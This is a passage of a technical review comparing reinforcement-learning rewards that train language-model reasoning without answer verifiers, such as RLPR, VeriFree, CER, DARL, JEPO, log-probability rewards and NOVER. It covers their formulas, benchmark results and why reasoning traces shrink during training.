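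The filter removes questions on which all traces do well or all do badly. Without it, accuracy fell by 2.9 points on TheoremQA and 1.4 on Minerva. The filter probably matters more for RLPR than for a method that does not divide by the standard deviation.

### How RLPR compares with a judge, rules and VeriFree

Yu and colleagues took their training questions from Ma and colleagues' collection and removed the mathematics, history and school-level questions. They then used a language model to keep only the questions that demanded more reasoning, which left about 77,000 of 232,000. They did not limit the length of the reference answers. At each training step the policy wrote eight responses to each of 768 questions, and training used no KL penalty.

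The average in the table covers seven tests: the three shown plus GPQA-Diamond, MATH-500, AIME 2024 and 638 held-out questions from the training collection. Several tests require written answers, which language models graded, so the results aren't limited to multiple-choice questions.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Average of seven tests | MMLU-Pro | TheoremQA | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base) | 40.9 | 45.3 | 41.4 | 37.6 |
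| VeriFree (rerun) | 49.4 | 53.8 | 47.6 | 49.0 |
| Trained judge (General-Reasoner) | 52.0 | 55.4 | 52.1 | 51.7 |
| Rule checker | 52.6 | 55.1 | 52.2 | 54.9 |
| RLPR | 53.6 | 56.0 | 55.4 | 56.5 |

The comparison with the rule checker is the cleanest because the two runs used the same questions and nearly the same settings. RLPR scores 1.0 point higher on average. Its largest gain is 3.2 points, on TheoremQA, and it scores 1.4 points lower on AIME. The rule checker comes close to RLPR on general questions, which fits the earlier finding that wrongly rejecting correct answers does limited damage.

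General-Reasoner differs from RLPR in its training questions as well as its reward, so the 1.6-point lead is weaker evidence about judges. Differences in testing can change scores by more than that. General-Reasoner's 7B model scored 58.7% when Zhou and colleagues tested it on the full MMLU-Pro, always taking the most probable token, and 55.4% when Yu and colleagues tested it on a sample of 1,000 questions.

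The VeriFree figure comes from a rerun by the developers of a competing method. They used the official code, tried two prompts and kept VeriFree's own, which did better. In a separate experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, VeriFree's performance dropped by 8 points with that prompt, while RLPR's stayed steady under three prompts. VeriFree may just be sensitive to its set-up, which would be a disadvantage, but a different one from having a worse reward.

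Since Qwen models can improve under uninformative rewards, the results on other models matter. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 35.9% before training, 38.5% after training with rule-based rewards and 42.3% after training with RLPR. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 averaged 19.9%, 25.3% and 26.0%. RLPR's 3.8-point lead over rule-based rewards on Llama is the largest in these experiments, but the comparison is less fair than the one on Qwen. Yu and colleagues filtered the questions for RLPR and made four updates per batch. For the rule-based runs, they made one update per batch and didn't filter the questions, because filtering would have removed over 90% of them.

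The ablation with the largest effect replaced the mean token probability with the likelihood of the whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. Accuracy fell to 33.5% on TheoremQA and 34.2% on Minerva, both below the untrained model. This is strong evidence against using the product with RLPR's other choices. The ablation is not a fair test of VeriFree, which discards long reference answers, does not divide by the standard deviation and has the extra answer term. It also does not show that the mean is the best alternative, and an independent comparison by Kwiatkowski and colleagues favors log-probabilities.

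### Checking the reward against human labels

Yu and colleagues also tested the reward directly. They sampled eight responses per question from an existing reasoning model, asked people to mark them, and kept 50 general and 50 mathematical questions that had both correct and incorrect responses. They measured how well each reward separated correct from incorrect responses using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct response scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

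On general questions, the rule checker had an AUC of 0.61 and Ma and colleagues' trained judge had 0.69. On mathematics, the rule checker had 0.95 and the judge had 0.92. Yu and colleagues report that the mean token probability beat the judge by at least 20% on general questions and 2% on mathematics, and that it still beat the judge on both when a model with only half a billion parameters computed the probabilities.

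With 50 questions per set, these figures are rough. If the AUC varied between questions with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average would have a standard error of about 0.04. The difference between rules and the judge could then easily be due to chance, but the probability reward's lead on general questions looks too large for that.

AUC also puts a checker that can only accept or reject at a disadvantage. For such a checker, AUC is the average of the share of correct answers it accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects. A checker that rejected every wrong answer but accepted only 22% of the correct ones, the share Ma and colleagues found for rules on similar data, would score 0.61, the same value Yu and colleagues measured. A checker with a low AUC of this kind can still be useful for training, as the strong results of the rule-trained Qwen model show.

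The test has two further limits as evidence about exploitation. One model wrote the responses and others supplied the probabilities, whereas in training the policy scores its own traces and may share their mistakes. The model that wrote the responses also hadn't been trained to raise this reward. Yu and colleagues did check whether the reward simply favored long or uncertain responses before training. It did not, with average correlations of about −0.06 with length and 0.06 with entropy.

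### Correct answers in other words

Averaging token probabilities helps when one word of a reference answer is unusual. It does little when the policy would word the whole answer differently, and nothing when the reference is a single token, since the mean and the product are then equal. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (Xiao, Xu and Cao, 2026) gives the example of a training question, "Is quantum physics deterministic?", whose reference answer is "No". The policy's 16 answers used 10 different wordings, such as "Quantum physics is not deterministic", and only two were just "No".

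Supplying more reference answers, the obvious remedy, improved VeriFree only slightly when Zhou and colleagues tried it on about 12,000 maths problems. To get the extra answers, they sampled from an 8-billion-parameter model already trained with rule-based rewards and kept the answers that a rule checker marked correct. They then used VeriFree to train one 1.7-billion-parameter model on the original answers and another on the extended sets, and compared the two on four maths tests.

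This suggests that in mathematics one reference is nearly enough. A policy can learn that the dataset uses 8/5 rather than 1.6, and the other forms then hardly matter. The result is much weaker evidence about prose, where a dataset has no single convention to learn. The experiment also needed a checker to find the equivalent answers, and legal and medical explanations lack such a checker.

### Using other traces to recognise a paraphrase

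Conditional Expectation Reward, or CER, which Xiao and colleagues published in March 2026, avoids the need for a list of accepted answers. The policy samples several traces $z_1, \dots, z_M$ and an answer after each. To score an answer $y$, the program computes

$$R(y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{M} \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z_j)\,\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z_j)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z_j)}$$

This averages the reference answer's probability over the traces, giving more weight to traces that make $y$ likely. The idea is that two wordings of the same answer become likely after the same traces. The table shows invented probabilities for three answers after three traces. The third trace argues for the wrong conclusion.

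| Answer | After trace 1 | After trace 2 | After trace 3 | CER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (reference) | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| "It is not deterministic" | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| "Yes" | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.07 |

For the second answer, the calculation is (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.50 + 0.02 × 0.05) / 0.72 = 0.53. The paraphrase gets the same reward as the exact match, although the program never compares their meanings. An exact-match reward would score the paraphrase 0.

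The method needs varied traces. Without the third trace, "Yes" would also score 0.53, because "No" is likely after every remaining trace. A wrong answer that follows good reasoning can therefore earn full reward. With only one trace, the answer's own probability cancels, and $R(y)$ is just the probability of the reference, whatever answer the policy gave.

Xiao and colleagues prove that the expected value of the ideal CER, with unlimited traces, equals the policy's chance of producing the exact reference answer. Training with CER can still make paraphrases more likely, because Xiao and colleagues treat CER as a fixed number when they compute the gradient, even though it changes with the policy. The full gradient of the ideal objective would be the same as for exact matching, which should gain nothing from paraphrases.

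CER also gives partial credit. On the question of how many positive multiples of 7 below 1,000 end in the digit 3, the correct answer, 14, scored 0.752, while 13 scored 0.313 and 94 scored 0.00004. Xiao and colleagues attribute these scores to how close each answer is to 14. Yu and colleagues similarly argue that if the correct answer is 200, then 199 is generally better than 1.

The formula rewards 13 because traces that make 13 likely also leave the reference answer, 14, fairly likely, not because it measures numerical distance. Partial credit is reasonable here, since anyone who lists 63, 133, 203 and so on up to 973 and then miscounts by one has solved most of the problem. In other cases, a trace that leads to a wrong answer may leave the reference answer fairly likely for bad reasons, and it would still earn partial credit. The evidence on partial credit in mathematics is mixed. When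 Yu and colleagues combined their probability reward with a rule checker on maths problems, accuracy rose from 44.8% to 48.8% on TheoremQA but fell from 50.0% to 49.0% on Minerva.

Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models on 50,000 university-level questions outside mathematics. The table shows average accuracy on six tests and the smaller model's training time on four Nvidia H100 processors.

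| Reward | 4B model | 8B model | Hours (4B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 46.5 | 49.5 | 45.2 |
| VeriFree | 44.9 | 48.4 | 58.7 |
| Rule checker | 47.6 | 51.7 | 54.7 |
| Trained judge | 47.7 | 51.8 | 57.5 |
| CER, 16 traces | 48.7 | 52.3 | 67.4 |

CER ranks first at both sizes, though at 8B it leads the judge by only half a point. It also takes the longest, because the program has to score each distinct answer after each of the 16 traces. With four traces, the 4B run took 55.6 hours and averaged 48.0%, a better balance of time and accuracy than the judge. When Xiao and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, CER roughly matched the rule checker, scoring 47.6% against 47.7% with the smaller model and 50.8% against 51.1% with the larger. Averaging the CER and rule rewards gave slightly better results than either alone in both settings.

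It is surprising that VeriFree scored below exact matching, since it is supposed to have the same expected reward with less noise. Differences between Xiao and colleagues' rerun and the original may partly explain this. Their 4B VeriFree model scored 58.7% on MMLU-Pro, whereas Zhou and colleagues, who trained theirs for longer and on different questions, reported 63.5%. With mathematical training data, VeriFree beat exact matching by 5.0 points at 4B.

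Four of these tests are maths competitions or problem sets that a rule checker can mark, and two are multiple-choice. The scores show that the reward can train a capable model, but not that the model has become better at giving correct answers in its own words, which is what CER is for. Xiao and colleagues also did not compare CER with RLPR.

### A bonus for departing from the reference

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DARL*, start from the worry that RLPR overfits to the wording of the reference answers. Their method, published in January 2026, adds a bonus for answers that depart from the reference within limits. Write $r(y)$ for the mean token probability of an answer $y$ after the trace. The reward is

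$$\bar{r} = \alpha\, r(y^*) + \beta\,\Delta\,\mathbb{1}\{\Delta \le r(y^*)/\gamma\}, \qquad \Delta = \max\big(r(y^*) - r(y),\ 0\big)$$

The policy earns the bonus when its answer is somewhat less probable than the reference, but within a limit. By default, $\alpha$ is 0.99, $\beta$ is 0.01 and $\gamma$ is 10. If the reference scores 0.90, the difference must be at most 0.09, so an answer scoring 0.84 qualifies and one scoring 0.70 does not. The limit widens as the reference becomes more probable, which allows a larger difference on questions the policy can already answer.

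Huang and colleagues reason that if both answers are probable after the same trace, they probably mean the same thing. The easy tokens make this a weak test. Two ten-word sentences that differ only in "enforceable" and "unenforceable" can have mean probabilities within 0.09 of each other, and the opposite conclusion would then be rewarded as if it were the same answer in different words.

The bonus is also tiny, at most 0.01 × $r(y^*)$/10, or a thousandth of the reference answer's score. Under GRPO, it could matter mainly when the rewards in a group are almost identical, because dividing by their standard deviation then magnifies it.

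The reported gains are nevertheless large. On seven tests of logic, programming and writing, the Qwen model averaged 46.5% with DARL and 37.0% with RLPR, while the Llama model averaged 43.5% and 37.0%. But the ablation suggests that most of the Qwen gain doesn't come from the diversity bonus. On three of those tests, RLPR averaged 52.8% and DARL 62.6%. Huang and colleagues' own training run without the bonus averaged 59.2%, which accounts for about two thirds of the difference. The remaining third includes a 5.5-point gain on HumanEval+, a small programming test on which this amounts to nine problems.

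On six reasoning tests, DARL raised the Qwen average from 50.0% to 51.3%, and nearly all of the increase came from AIME 2024, which has only 30 questions. The Llama average rose only from 38.1% to 38.2%.

Huang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite the reference answers, and people checked 2,000 of the rewrites and found them all valid. During training, the policy trained with DARL assigned higher average log-probabilities to both the original answers and the rewrites than the policy trained with RLPR did. This is direct evidence that a policy can assign more probability to paraphrases without assigning less to the reference.

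The writing scores also support their original worry, at least for Llama. On WritingBench, which is graded by a trained critic model, RLPR lowered Llama's score from 66.3 to 53.5, while DARL raised it to 71.6. RLPR raised Qwen's score from 38.3 to 67.5, but that base model had not been trained to follow instructions, so it had more to gain. RLPR's lead over VeriFree also did not extend to the seven tests of logic, programming and writing, where VeriFree averaged 43.6% with Qwen, 6.6 points above RLPR. Adding the DARL bonus to VeriFree raised this average to 44.8%.

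### Rewarding the steps of a trace

All these rewards give a trace a single score based on where it leads. *P2S* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues) also scores its steps. Given the question and the reference answer, the policy writes several model solutions, and P2S keeps the one that makes the reference answer most probable. It then splits each ordinary trace into steps and measures how much the text up to each step raises the log-probability of some remaining part of the model solution, compared with a masked version of the same text. Later steps count for more, and the last one receives the log-probability of the reference answer as its reward. P2S uses these scores only when no trace in the group has produced a correct answer, since an outcome reward gives no signal in that case.

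The experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and questions with answers of up to 50 characters. Three language models graded the answers. On DROP, a reading test that involves counting and arithmetic, P2S averaged 70.7%, compared with 67.6% for RLPR, 66.7% for Direct Reasoning Optimization and 63.3% for VeriFree. None of the methods improved much on medical questions, where the score was 21.8% before training, 24.3% with P2S and 22.9% with RLPR.

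After supervised training, GRPO with a much simpler reward, word overlap with the reference, did about as well as RLPR, scoring 68.4% on DROP and 22.4% on the medical questions. For short answers, the policy's probabilities may therefore add little to counting shared words. However, the comparison may be unfair to RLPR, because Zhong and colleagues define it as a sum of log-probabilities, and Yu and colleagues' main change was to average the probabilities themselves.

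## Log-probability rewards and long answers

VeriFree's reward breaks down on long answers because it is the product of the probabilities of all the answer's tokens. If a reference answer has 200 tokens and the policy gives each a probability of 0.7, the whole answer has a probability of about $10^{-31}$. A better trace that raises each token's probability to 0.71 makes the answer 17 times as probable, but the reward is still about $2 \times 10^{-30}$. RLOO would turn these rewards into advantages too small to change the weights. GRPO would scale them up, but the trace that makes the answer most probable would then get nearly all the credit in its group, even if it raised each token's probability only slightly.

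RLPR's mean token probability avoids the problem, since the same two traces score 0.70 and 0.71. The other solution is to take the logarithm.

### A sum instead of a product

The log-probability reward adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities:

$$R(z) = \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, z, y^*_{<t})$$

With natural logarithms, the two traces score −71.3 and −68.5, a difference large enough to learn from. All the rewards are negative, but this does no harm because training subtracts the group's average as a baseline. Pretraining also maximises the log-probability of text, one token at a time, so this reward applies a familiar objective to reasoning.

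The logarithm changes the reward on short answers too. Raising the reference answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.01 adds 2.3, as much as raising it from 0.1 to 1. Under VeriFree, the same two increases add 0.009 and 0.9. The log reward therefore gives a usable signal on questions the policy almost always gets wrong. *GeneralThinker* (2026) applies the same sum of log-probabilities to short boxed answers because a verifier's 0 or 1 gives little information about how close a trace came to the correct answer.

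The gradient again has two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)\big]$$

The trace term now uses the log-probability as its reward, and the answer term has a weight of 1, whereas VeriFree weights it by the answer's probability. This difference is why Zhou and colleagues object that log rewards reinforce flawed traces. If the trace is empty, only the answer term remains, and the method becomes supervised fine-tuning, the standard way of training a model to reproduce example answers. Experiments on long answers therefore have to show that the trace adds something.

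Some versions divide the reward by the number of tokens in the reference answer. All traces for one question share the same reference, so the division only changes how heavily questions with long answers count in training.

### The trace as a hidden variable

The log-probability reward also follows from treating the trace as a hidden variable, one that the dataset doesn't record. The data contain questions and answers, but not the reasoning between them. The probability that the policy gives the reference answer, whatever trace it happens to write, is an average over traces, and the natural aim is to maximise the logarithm of that average. A handful of sampled traces gives a biased estimate of this logarithm's gradient, so researchers use a substitute. Because the logarithm is a concave function, Jensen's inequality guarantees that the log of an average is at least as large as the average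 of the logs:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \log \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the expected log-probability reward. Training on it raises a lower bound on the quantity of interest.

Suppose the policy writes one of two traces with equal chance, and the reference answer has a probability of 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other. The policy then gives the reference answer half the time, so its true log-probability is log 0.5, or −0.69. The bound is the average of the two logs, −1.20, which is 0.51 too low. If every trace gave the answer a probability of 0.5, the policy would be right just as often, but the bound would equal the true value of −0.69. The bound thus favours policies whose traces all make the reference answer equally likely, which is trivially true of a policy that always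 leaves the trace empty.

In *Language Models are Hidden Reasoners*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2024) subtracted a KL penalty from LaTRO's log-probability reward to keep the traces close to those of the starting model. The average penalty is never negative, so the result is still a lower bound, but a looser one. They set the penalty's strength, $\beta$, to 0.05 for GSM8K's school word problems and 0.25 for ARC-Challenge's school science questions. Both values are far above the 0.001 that DeepSeek used.

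LaTRO raised average accuracy on GSM8K from 65.8% to 78.3% across three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, while supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions reached 68.7%. On ARC-Challenge, LaTRO raised the average by only one point. Chen and colleagues picked the checkpoint with the best test accuracy for every method, which inflates the scores of all the trained models. Their experiments show that a log reward can train reasoning without worked examples, but all the answers were short.

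JEPO tightens the bound instead. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, averaged the probabilities of several traces before taking the logarithm:

$$\mathcal{L}^{(n)} = \mathbb{E}_{z_1, \dots, z_n}\Big[\log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z_i)\Big]$$

With $n = 1$ the bound is the plain log reward, and it approaches the exact value as $n$ grows. In the two-trace example, it rises from −1.20 with one sample to −0.95 with two.

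JEPO sets a trace's advantage to the log of the group's average probability of the reference answer minus the log of the average without that trace. For four traces that give the reference answer probabilities of 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, the advantages are 0.81, −0.20, −0.20 and −0.11. The plain log reward with RLOO gives 1.85, −0.92, −0.92 and about 0. The two methods differ most when a trace fails completely. If one of the traces at 0.1 had scored $10^{-6}$ instead, its advantage would have been −12.4 under the plain reward and −0.29 under JEPO. The smaller penalty seems right, since one failed attempt among several barely lowers the policy's overall chance of giving the answer.

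JEPO also divides the answer term among the traces in proportion to their probabilities, here 67%, 8%, 8% and 17%. A flawed trace gets little weight if another trace in the group did better. But the weights still sum to 1 when every trace is poor, and Tang and colleagues found that this encouraged memorisation on short answers. They therefore multiplied the term by 0.01 or less for short answers and by about 1 for long ones.

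The JEPO experiments used Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. On the MATH collection of competition problems, JEPO roughly matched training with a rule checker at 8B and did slightly better at 70B. The experiments also covered about 22,000 harder problems, with answers such as whole inequalities. For at least 40% of these problems, the rule checker could not verify the answer. When a rule checker and a judge together marked the answers, JEPO did slightly better than rule-based training. The best overall results came from using the rule checker when at least one sampled answer passed it and JEPO when none did.

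### Similar accuracy and lower perplexity on short answers

In February 2026, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, most of them at Meta, published a direct comparison of these rewards. They trained two instruction-tuned models with 3 billion parameters each, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. Two datasets had answers a program can check: MATH, with about 7,000 training problems, and DeepScaleR, a harder mathematics set with about 39,000. They sampled 32 traces of up to 1,024 tokens for each question and used RLOO to compute the advantages. The baseline reward was 1 for an exact match with the reference and 0 otherwise, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

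They measured accuracy with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, and with sampling at temperature 1, which draws each token according to the policy's probabilities. They also measured the perplexity of the reference answers. The figures are averages over two training runs.

| Model and dataset | Reward | Greedy accuracy (%) | Sampled accuracy (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
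| Llama, MATH | 0/1 | 42.7 | 41.4 | 13.9 |
| Llama, MATH | Log-probability | 43.3 | 34.7 | 2.2 |
| Llama, MATH | Probability | 44.2 | 41.4 | 7.1 |
| Qwen, MATH | 0/1 | 55.9 | 55.4 | 8.3 |
| Qwen, MATH | Log-probability | 56.8 | 44.2 | 1.6 |
| Qwen, MATH | Probability | 56.5 | 53.3 | 5.9 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 0/1 | 28.6 | 28.5 | 16.9 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | Log-probability | 32.4 | 18.0 | 2.3 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | Probability | 31.8 | 28.5 | 10.3 |
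| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 0/1 | 38.3 | 38.6 | 34.9 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | Log-probability | 37.9 | 25.8 | 1.8 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | Probability | 38.7 | 36.8 | 15.3 |

With greedy decoding, the three rewards perform nearly equally well. Kwiatkowski and colleagues write that every likelihood reward beat the 0/1 reward at this group size, but the log-probability reward did slightly worse than the 0/1 reward with Qwen on DeepScaleR. With four traces per question, the 0/1 reward beat the log-probability reward by 1.5 to 1.7 points in three of the four settings.

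Perplexity separates the rewards much more clearly. A perplexity of 13.9 means a typical probability of about 0.07 for each token of the reference answer, and 2.2 means about 0.45. A log score discourages overconfidence because it heavily penalises a policy that gives the reference answer a probability near zero.

The same property explains the drop in sampled accuracy. A policy trained on log-probabilities keeps some probability on several plausible answers. Greedy decoding ignores the less likely ones, but sampling sometimes picks them. With Llama, accuracy falls from 43.3% to 34.7% on MATH and by almost half on DeepScaleR. This matters for any method that samples many answers, including majority voting. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suspect this drop also explains why the plain log reward looked weak in Tang and colleagues' MATH experiments, which sampled at temperature 1.

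JEPO suffers less from this. With four traces per question, its sampled accuracy was 3.5 to 6.2 points higher than the plain log reward's in all four settings. Kwiatkowski and colleagues concluded from the greedy-decoding results that JEPO was not worth its extra complexity, but it might be for someone who intends to sample answers.

Supervised fine-tuning without reasoning traces did badly on these datasets. It lowered Llama's greedy accuracy on MATH from 17.1% to 14.4%, and it left a higher perplexity than training with the log reward did (2.6 against 2.2). The traces therefore carried information about the short answers.

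### Long answers without a trace

The other two datasets had no checker. NuminaProof contains mathematical proofs, and Alpaca contains general instructions with mostly long replies. Each supplied about 50,000 training examples. Kwiatkowski and colleagues used four traces per question and no KL penalty, then measured perplexity on 1,000 held-out examples. Each cell in the table gives the perplexity of the reference answers, followed by the average trace length in tokens.

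| Training | Llama, proofs | Qwen, proofs | Llama, Alpaca | Qwen, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.62 / 474 | 3.27 / 226 | 3.85 / 134 | 4.04 / 84 |
| Probability | 3.62 / 470 | 3.27 / 225 | 4.84 / 59 | 3.66 / 17 |
| Mean token probability | 3.05 / 9 | 2.78 / 10 | 2.59 / 9 | 2.46 / 15 |
| Log-probability | 3.04 / 9 | 2.77 / 5 | 2.56 / 14 | 2.44 / 17 |
| JEPO | 3.04 / 34 | 2.78 / 14 | 2.57 / 15 | 2.45 / 17 |
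| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.04 / 5 | 2.77 / 5 | 2.56 / 5 | 2.44 / 5 |

Training with the log-probability reward matches supervised fine-tuning almost exactly because the reasoning traces have nearly disappeared, leaving little more than training on the reference answer. Qwen's traces on the proofs shrank from 226 tokens to almost nothing, since the reported lengths include formatting tokens and an empty trace counts as five. The remaining traces also have no effect on the answer. For Llama on the proofs, averaging over 32 traces gives the same log-probability as using one, which could not happen if some traces helped more than others.

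Using plain probability as the reward did not improve the models on proofs, as expected, because the probability of a long answer is close to zero. On Alpaca, it made Llama worse and Qwen slightly better. Alpaca includes some short replies, which probably supplied most of the signal. Mean token probability did nearly as well as the log reward, but the reasoning trace disappeared with it too, so the logarithm cannot be the only cause of the shrinking traces.

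Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the dataset's proof. A reasoning trace could help the policy write its own valid proof without making the dataset's proof more predictable, and this experiment would not detect that benefit. The result does show that likelihood rewards gave the policy no incentive to keep reasoning.

### Why the traces shrink

The log reward shortened the reasoning traces at first on both short and long answers, but they recovered only on short answers. On MATH, where answers are short, Qwen's traces ended at 381 tokens, up from 222 before training.

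Kwiatkowski and colleagues traced the initial drop to a correlation present before training. They had the untrained Llama model write 1,000 traces for each of 100 questions. Within a question, longer traces tended to go with a lower log-probability for the reference answer, on both MATH and the proofs. RLOO compares traces for the same question, so training favours shorter ones from the start. On MATH, the within-question correlation between length and plain probability was slightly positive, and training on probability did not produce the drop.

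Three remedies failed to make the trace useful on long answers:

- A stronger KL penalty kept the traces long, but the reference answers ended up less probable than without it.
- A length penalty subtracted a fixed amount for every token below a threshold of 100, 150, 300 or 500. It had the same result.
- A "warm start" first taught the model to write reference answers after its own untrained traces. This was meant to deal with the fact that the untrained model predicted the answer better straight after the question than after a trace. The traces then settled at about 100 to 200 tokens, but perplexity only matched that of supervised fine-tuning.

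Kwiatkowski and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The first is that long traces may take longer to learn, because it is hard to tell which of several hundred tokens led to a better answer. They point out that this doesn't explain why only the log rewards cause a drop on short answers, and that it suggests the length penalty should have helped. The second is that a model can reason internally as it writes a long answer, but a short answer has too few tokens for this. They suggest testing this on datasets with answers of intermediate length.

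A simpler reason may be that the policy predicts each token of a proof given all the earlier tokens of the correct proof. After a few sentences, the method is clear from those tokens, and a trace can add little. Suppose a trace contains the right approach and raises the probability of each of the first 20 tokens from 0.7 to 0.8, which adds 2.7 to the log reward. If it also lowers the probability of each of the other 180 tokens from 0.70 to 0.686, the log reward falls by 3.6. An empty trace would then score higher, although the policy needs the approach when it has to write the proof without the reference.

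Reasoning traces can also vanish without likelihood rewards. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) describes the same collapse under ordinary outcome rewards. It happened after about 70 steps, once the policy had learned to guess the label directly, which yielded at least as much reward as reasoning first. Forcing the models to reason helped Mistral-7B consistently but gave mixed results for Qwen2.5. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on examples without traces can quickly make a reasoning model stop writing them. The answer term in log-probability training resembles that kind of fine-tuning, so it may contribute to the collapse.

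### Two results in favour of reasoning

By contrast, JEPO predicted held-out proofs better than supervised fine-tuning did in its original experiments, where Tang and colleagues trained 8B and 70B models on about 52,000 proofs. At both sizes, it led after the same number of passes through the data and at the end of training. They estimated JEPO's log-probability from four traces, which understates it, so the true lead is if anything larger. They describe the traces on this kind of data as high-level outlines, which suggests that the traces had not vanished.

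Kwiatkowski and colleagues point to the difference in training. Tang and colleagues trained about ten times as long, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. Their models were also much larger, and a larger model may write more useful outlines. Still, JEPO's lead over supervised fine-tuning may not come entirely from reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model the same question and proof on every pass, while JEPO places a different trace between them each time, and this variety could reduce overfitting even if the traces contained nothing useful. When Tang and colleagues removed the supervised answer term, the model learned more slowly and levelled off at a worse score, so that term accounted for much of the progress. They did not have the models' own proofs graded, because long proofs were too hard to assess reliably.

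A more recent result comes from changing how the tokens count. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Native Reasoning Models*, argue that the mean token probability rewards empty traces because easy tokens dominate it. One of their rewards divides each token's probability by the probability it has with no trace at all:

$$R(z) \propto \sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{\pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, z, y^*_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})}$$

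A token whose probability rises from 0.9 to 0.95 with the trace contributes 1.06, while one whose probability rises from 0.05 to 0.5 contributes 10. The reward therefore depends mostly on tokens the policy could not have predicted without reasoning. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* has the same goal for reference answers of hundreds of tokens, and weights each token by how much its probability varies between traces.

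Wang and colleagues trained three pretrained Llama and Mistral models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 200,000 general questions and answers. They report that their method clearly beat supervised fine-tuning and earlier verifier-free methods, including VeriFree, RLPR and the log reward, with particularly large gains on complex reasoning. This is good evidence that a model can learn to reason from general written answers. But the tests were reasoning benchmarks and didn't measure how well a trace predicts or improves a long answer, so the results don't refute Kwiatkowski and colleagues' finding.

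### Judging the text instead of its likelihood

Two projects from the spring of 2025 tested likelihood rewards on free-form writing and had people or other models assess the output. *NOVER* (2025) scores a trace by the perplexity of the reference answer after it, with a correction for the trace's length:

$$P(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{\log \pi_p(y^* \mid x, z)}{n\,(1 + \log |z|)}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the reference answer, $|z|$ is the number in the trace, and $\pi_p$ is a copy of the policy that moves a tenth of the way towards the current policy every 100 steps. The program ranks the traces for a question by $P$ and bases the reward on the rank. On questions with objective answers, only the best trace gets a reward, while on open-ended tasks every trace gets a reward that depends on its rank. Ranking removes the numerical problem of long answers, because the size of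 the difference in $P$ between two traces no longer affects the reward.

Without further safeguards, training failed in two ways. Some runs produced ever longer and more garbled traces, and others shrank the trace to a keyword such as the subject of the question. The length correction may contribute to the first failure. If the tokens of the reference answer have an average log-probability of −1, $P$ is 1.28 after a 20-token trace and 1.17 after a 200-token trace, so the longer trace scores better even though the answer is no more probable.

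The full method also rewards traces that are both shorter and better than others in the group, and gives badly formatted responses no credit for their reasoning. With these additions and the slowly updated copy, training remained stable for more than 200,000 steps.

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 47.3% with NOVER and 38.9% after supervised fine-tuning across seven datasets, which included stories, translation and social reasoning. The 3-billion-parameter model averaged 39.4% with NOVER and 30.5% after supervised fine-tuning. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash marked the open-ended answers. Most of the training sets had only about 2,000 examples, which probably put supervised fine-tuning at a disadvantage.

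With the larger model, fine-tuning scored 29.7% on FANToM, which tests whether a model can track what characters in a conversation know, while reinforcement learning scored 23.4%. Some FANToM questions rest on a false premise, and the model should refuse to answer them. A model can learn to refuse from fine-tuning examples, but reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses the model already produces, and the base model rarely refused.

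A variation on the method needs no example stories. The model wrote a story and then an assessment of it. The reference was a set of writing criteria, so the story took the place of the reasoning trace. The 7B model's score on story writing rose from 50.8% to 64.4%, and human annotators preferred these stories on every criterion.

These results are compatible with Kwiatkowski and colleagues' experiments, in which the reasoning traces vanished. NOVER has no answer term to pull the policy towards supervised fine-tuning, and its tests measured the quality of the policy's own answers rather than its ability to predict the reference answer.

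Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, took on much longer references: whole chapters of novels. Their policy reads a summary of the story so far, character notes, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one, then writes a detailed plan. A frozen copy of the original model measures how much the plan helps it predict the real next chapter. They call the reward VR-CLI, for verifiable rewards via completion likelihood improvement, and base it on the percentage reduction in perplexity:

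$$I = 100 \times \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{PPL}(y^* \mid x, a)}{\mathrm{PPL}(y^* \mid x)}\right)$$

where $a$ is the plan. A reduction below 0.05% earns nothing, and the reward then rises in steps of 0.5 and 0.9 to a maximum of 1 at 2%. Such small percentages can still be meaningful, since they apply to every token of a chapter. Before training, the plans of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model made the real chapter very slightly harder to predict, by 0.06% on average.

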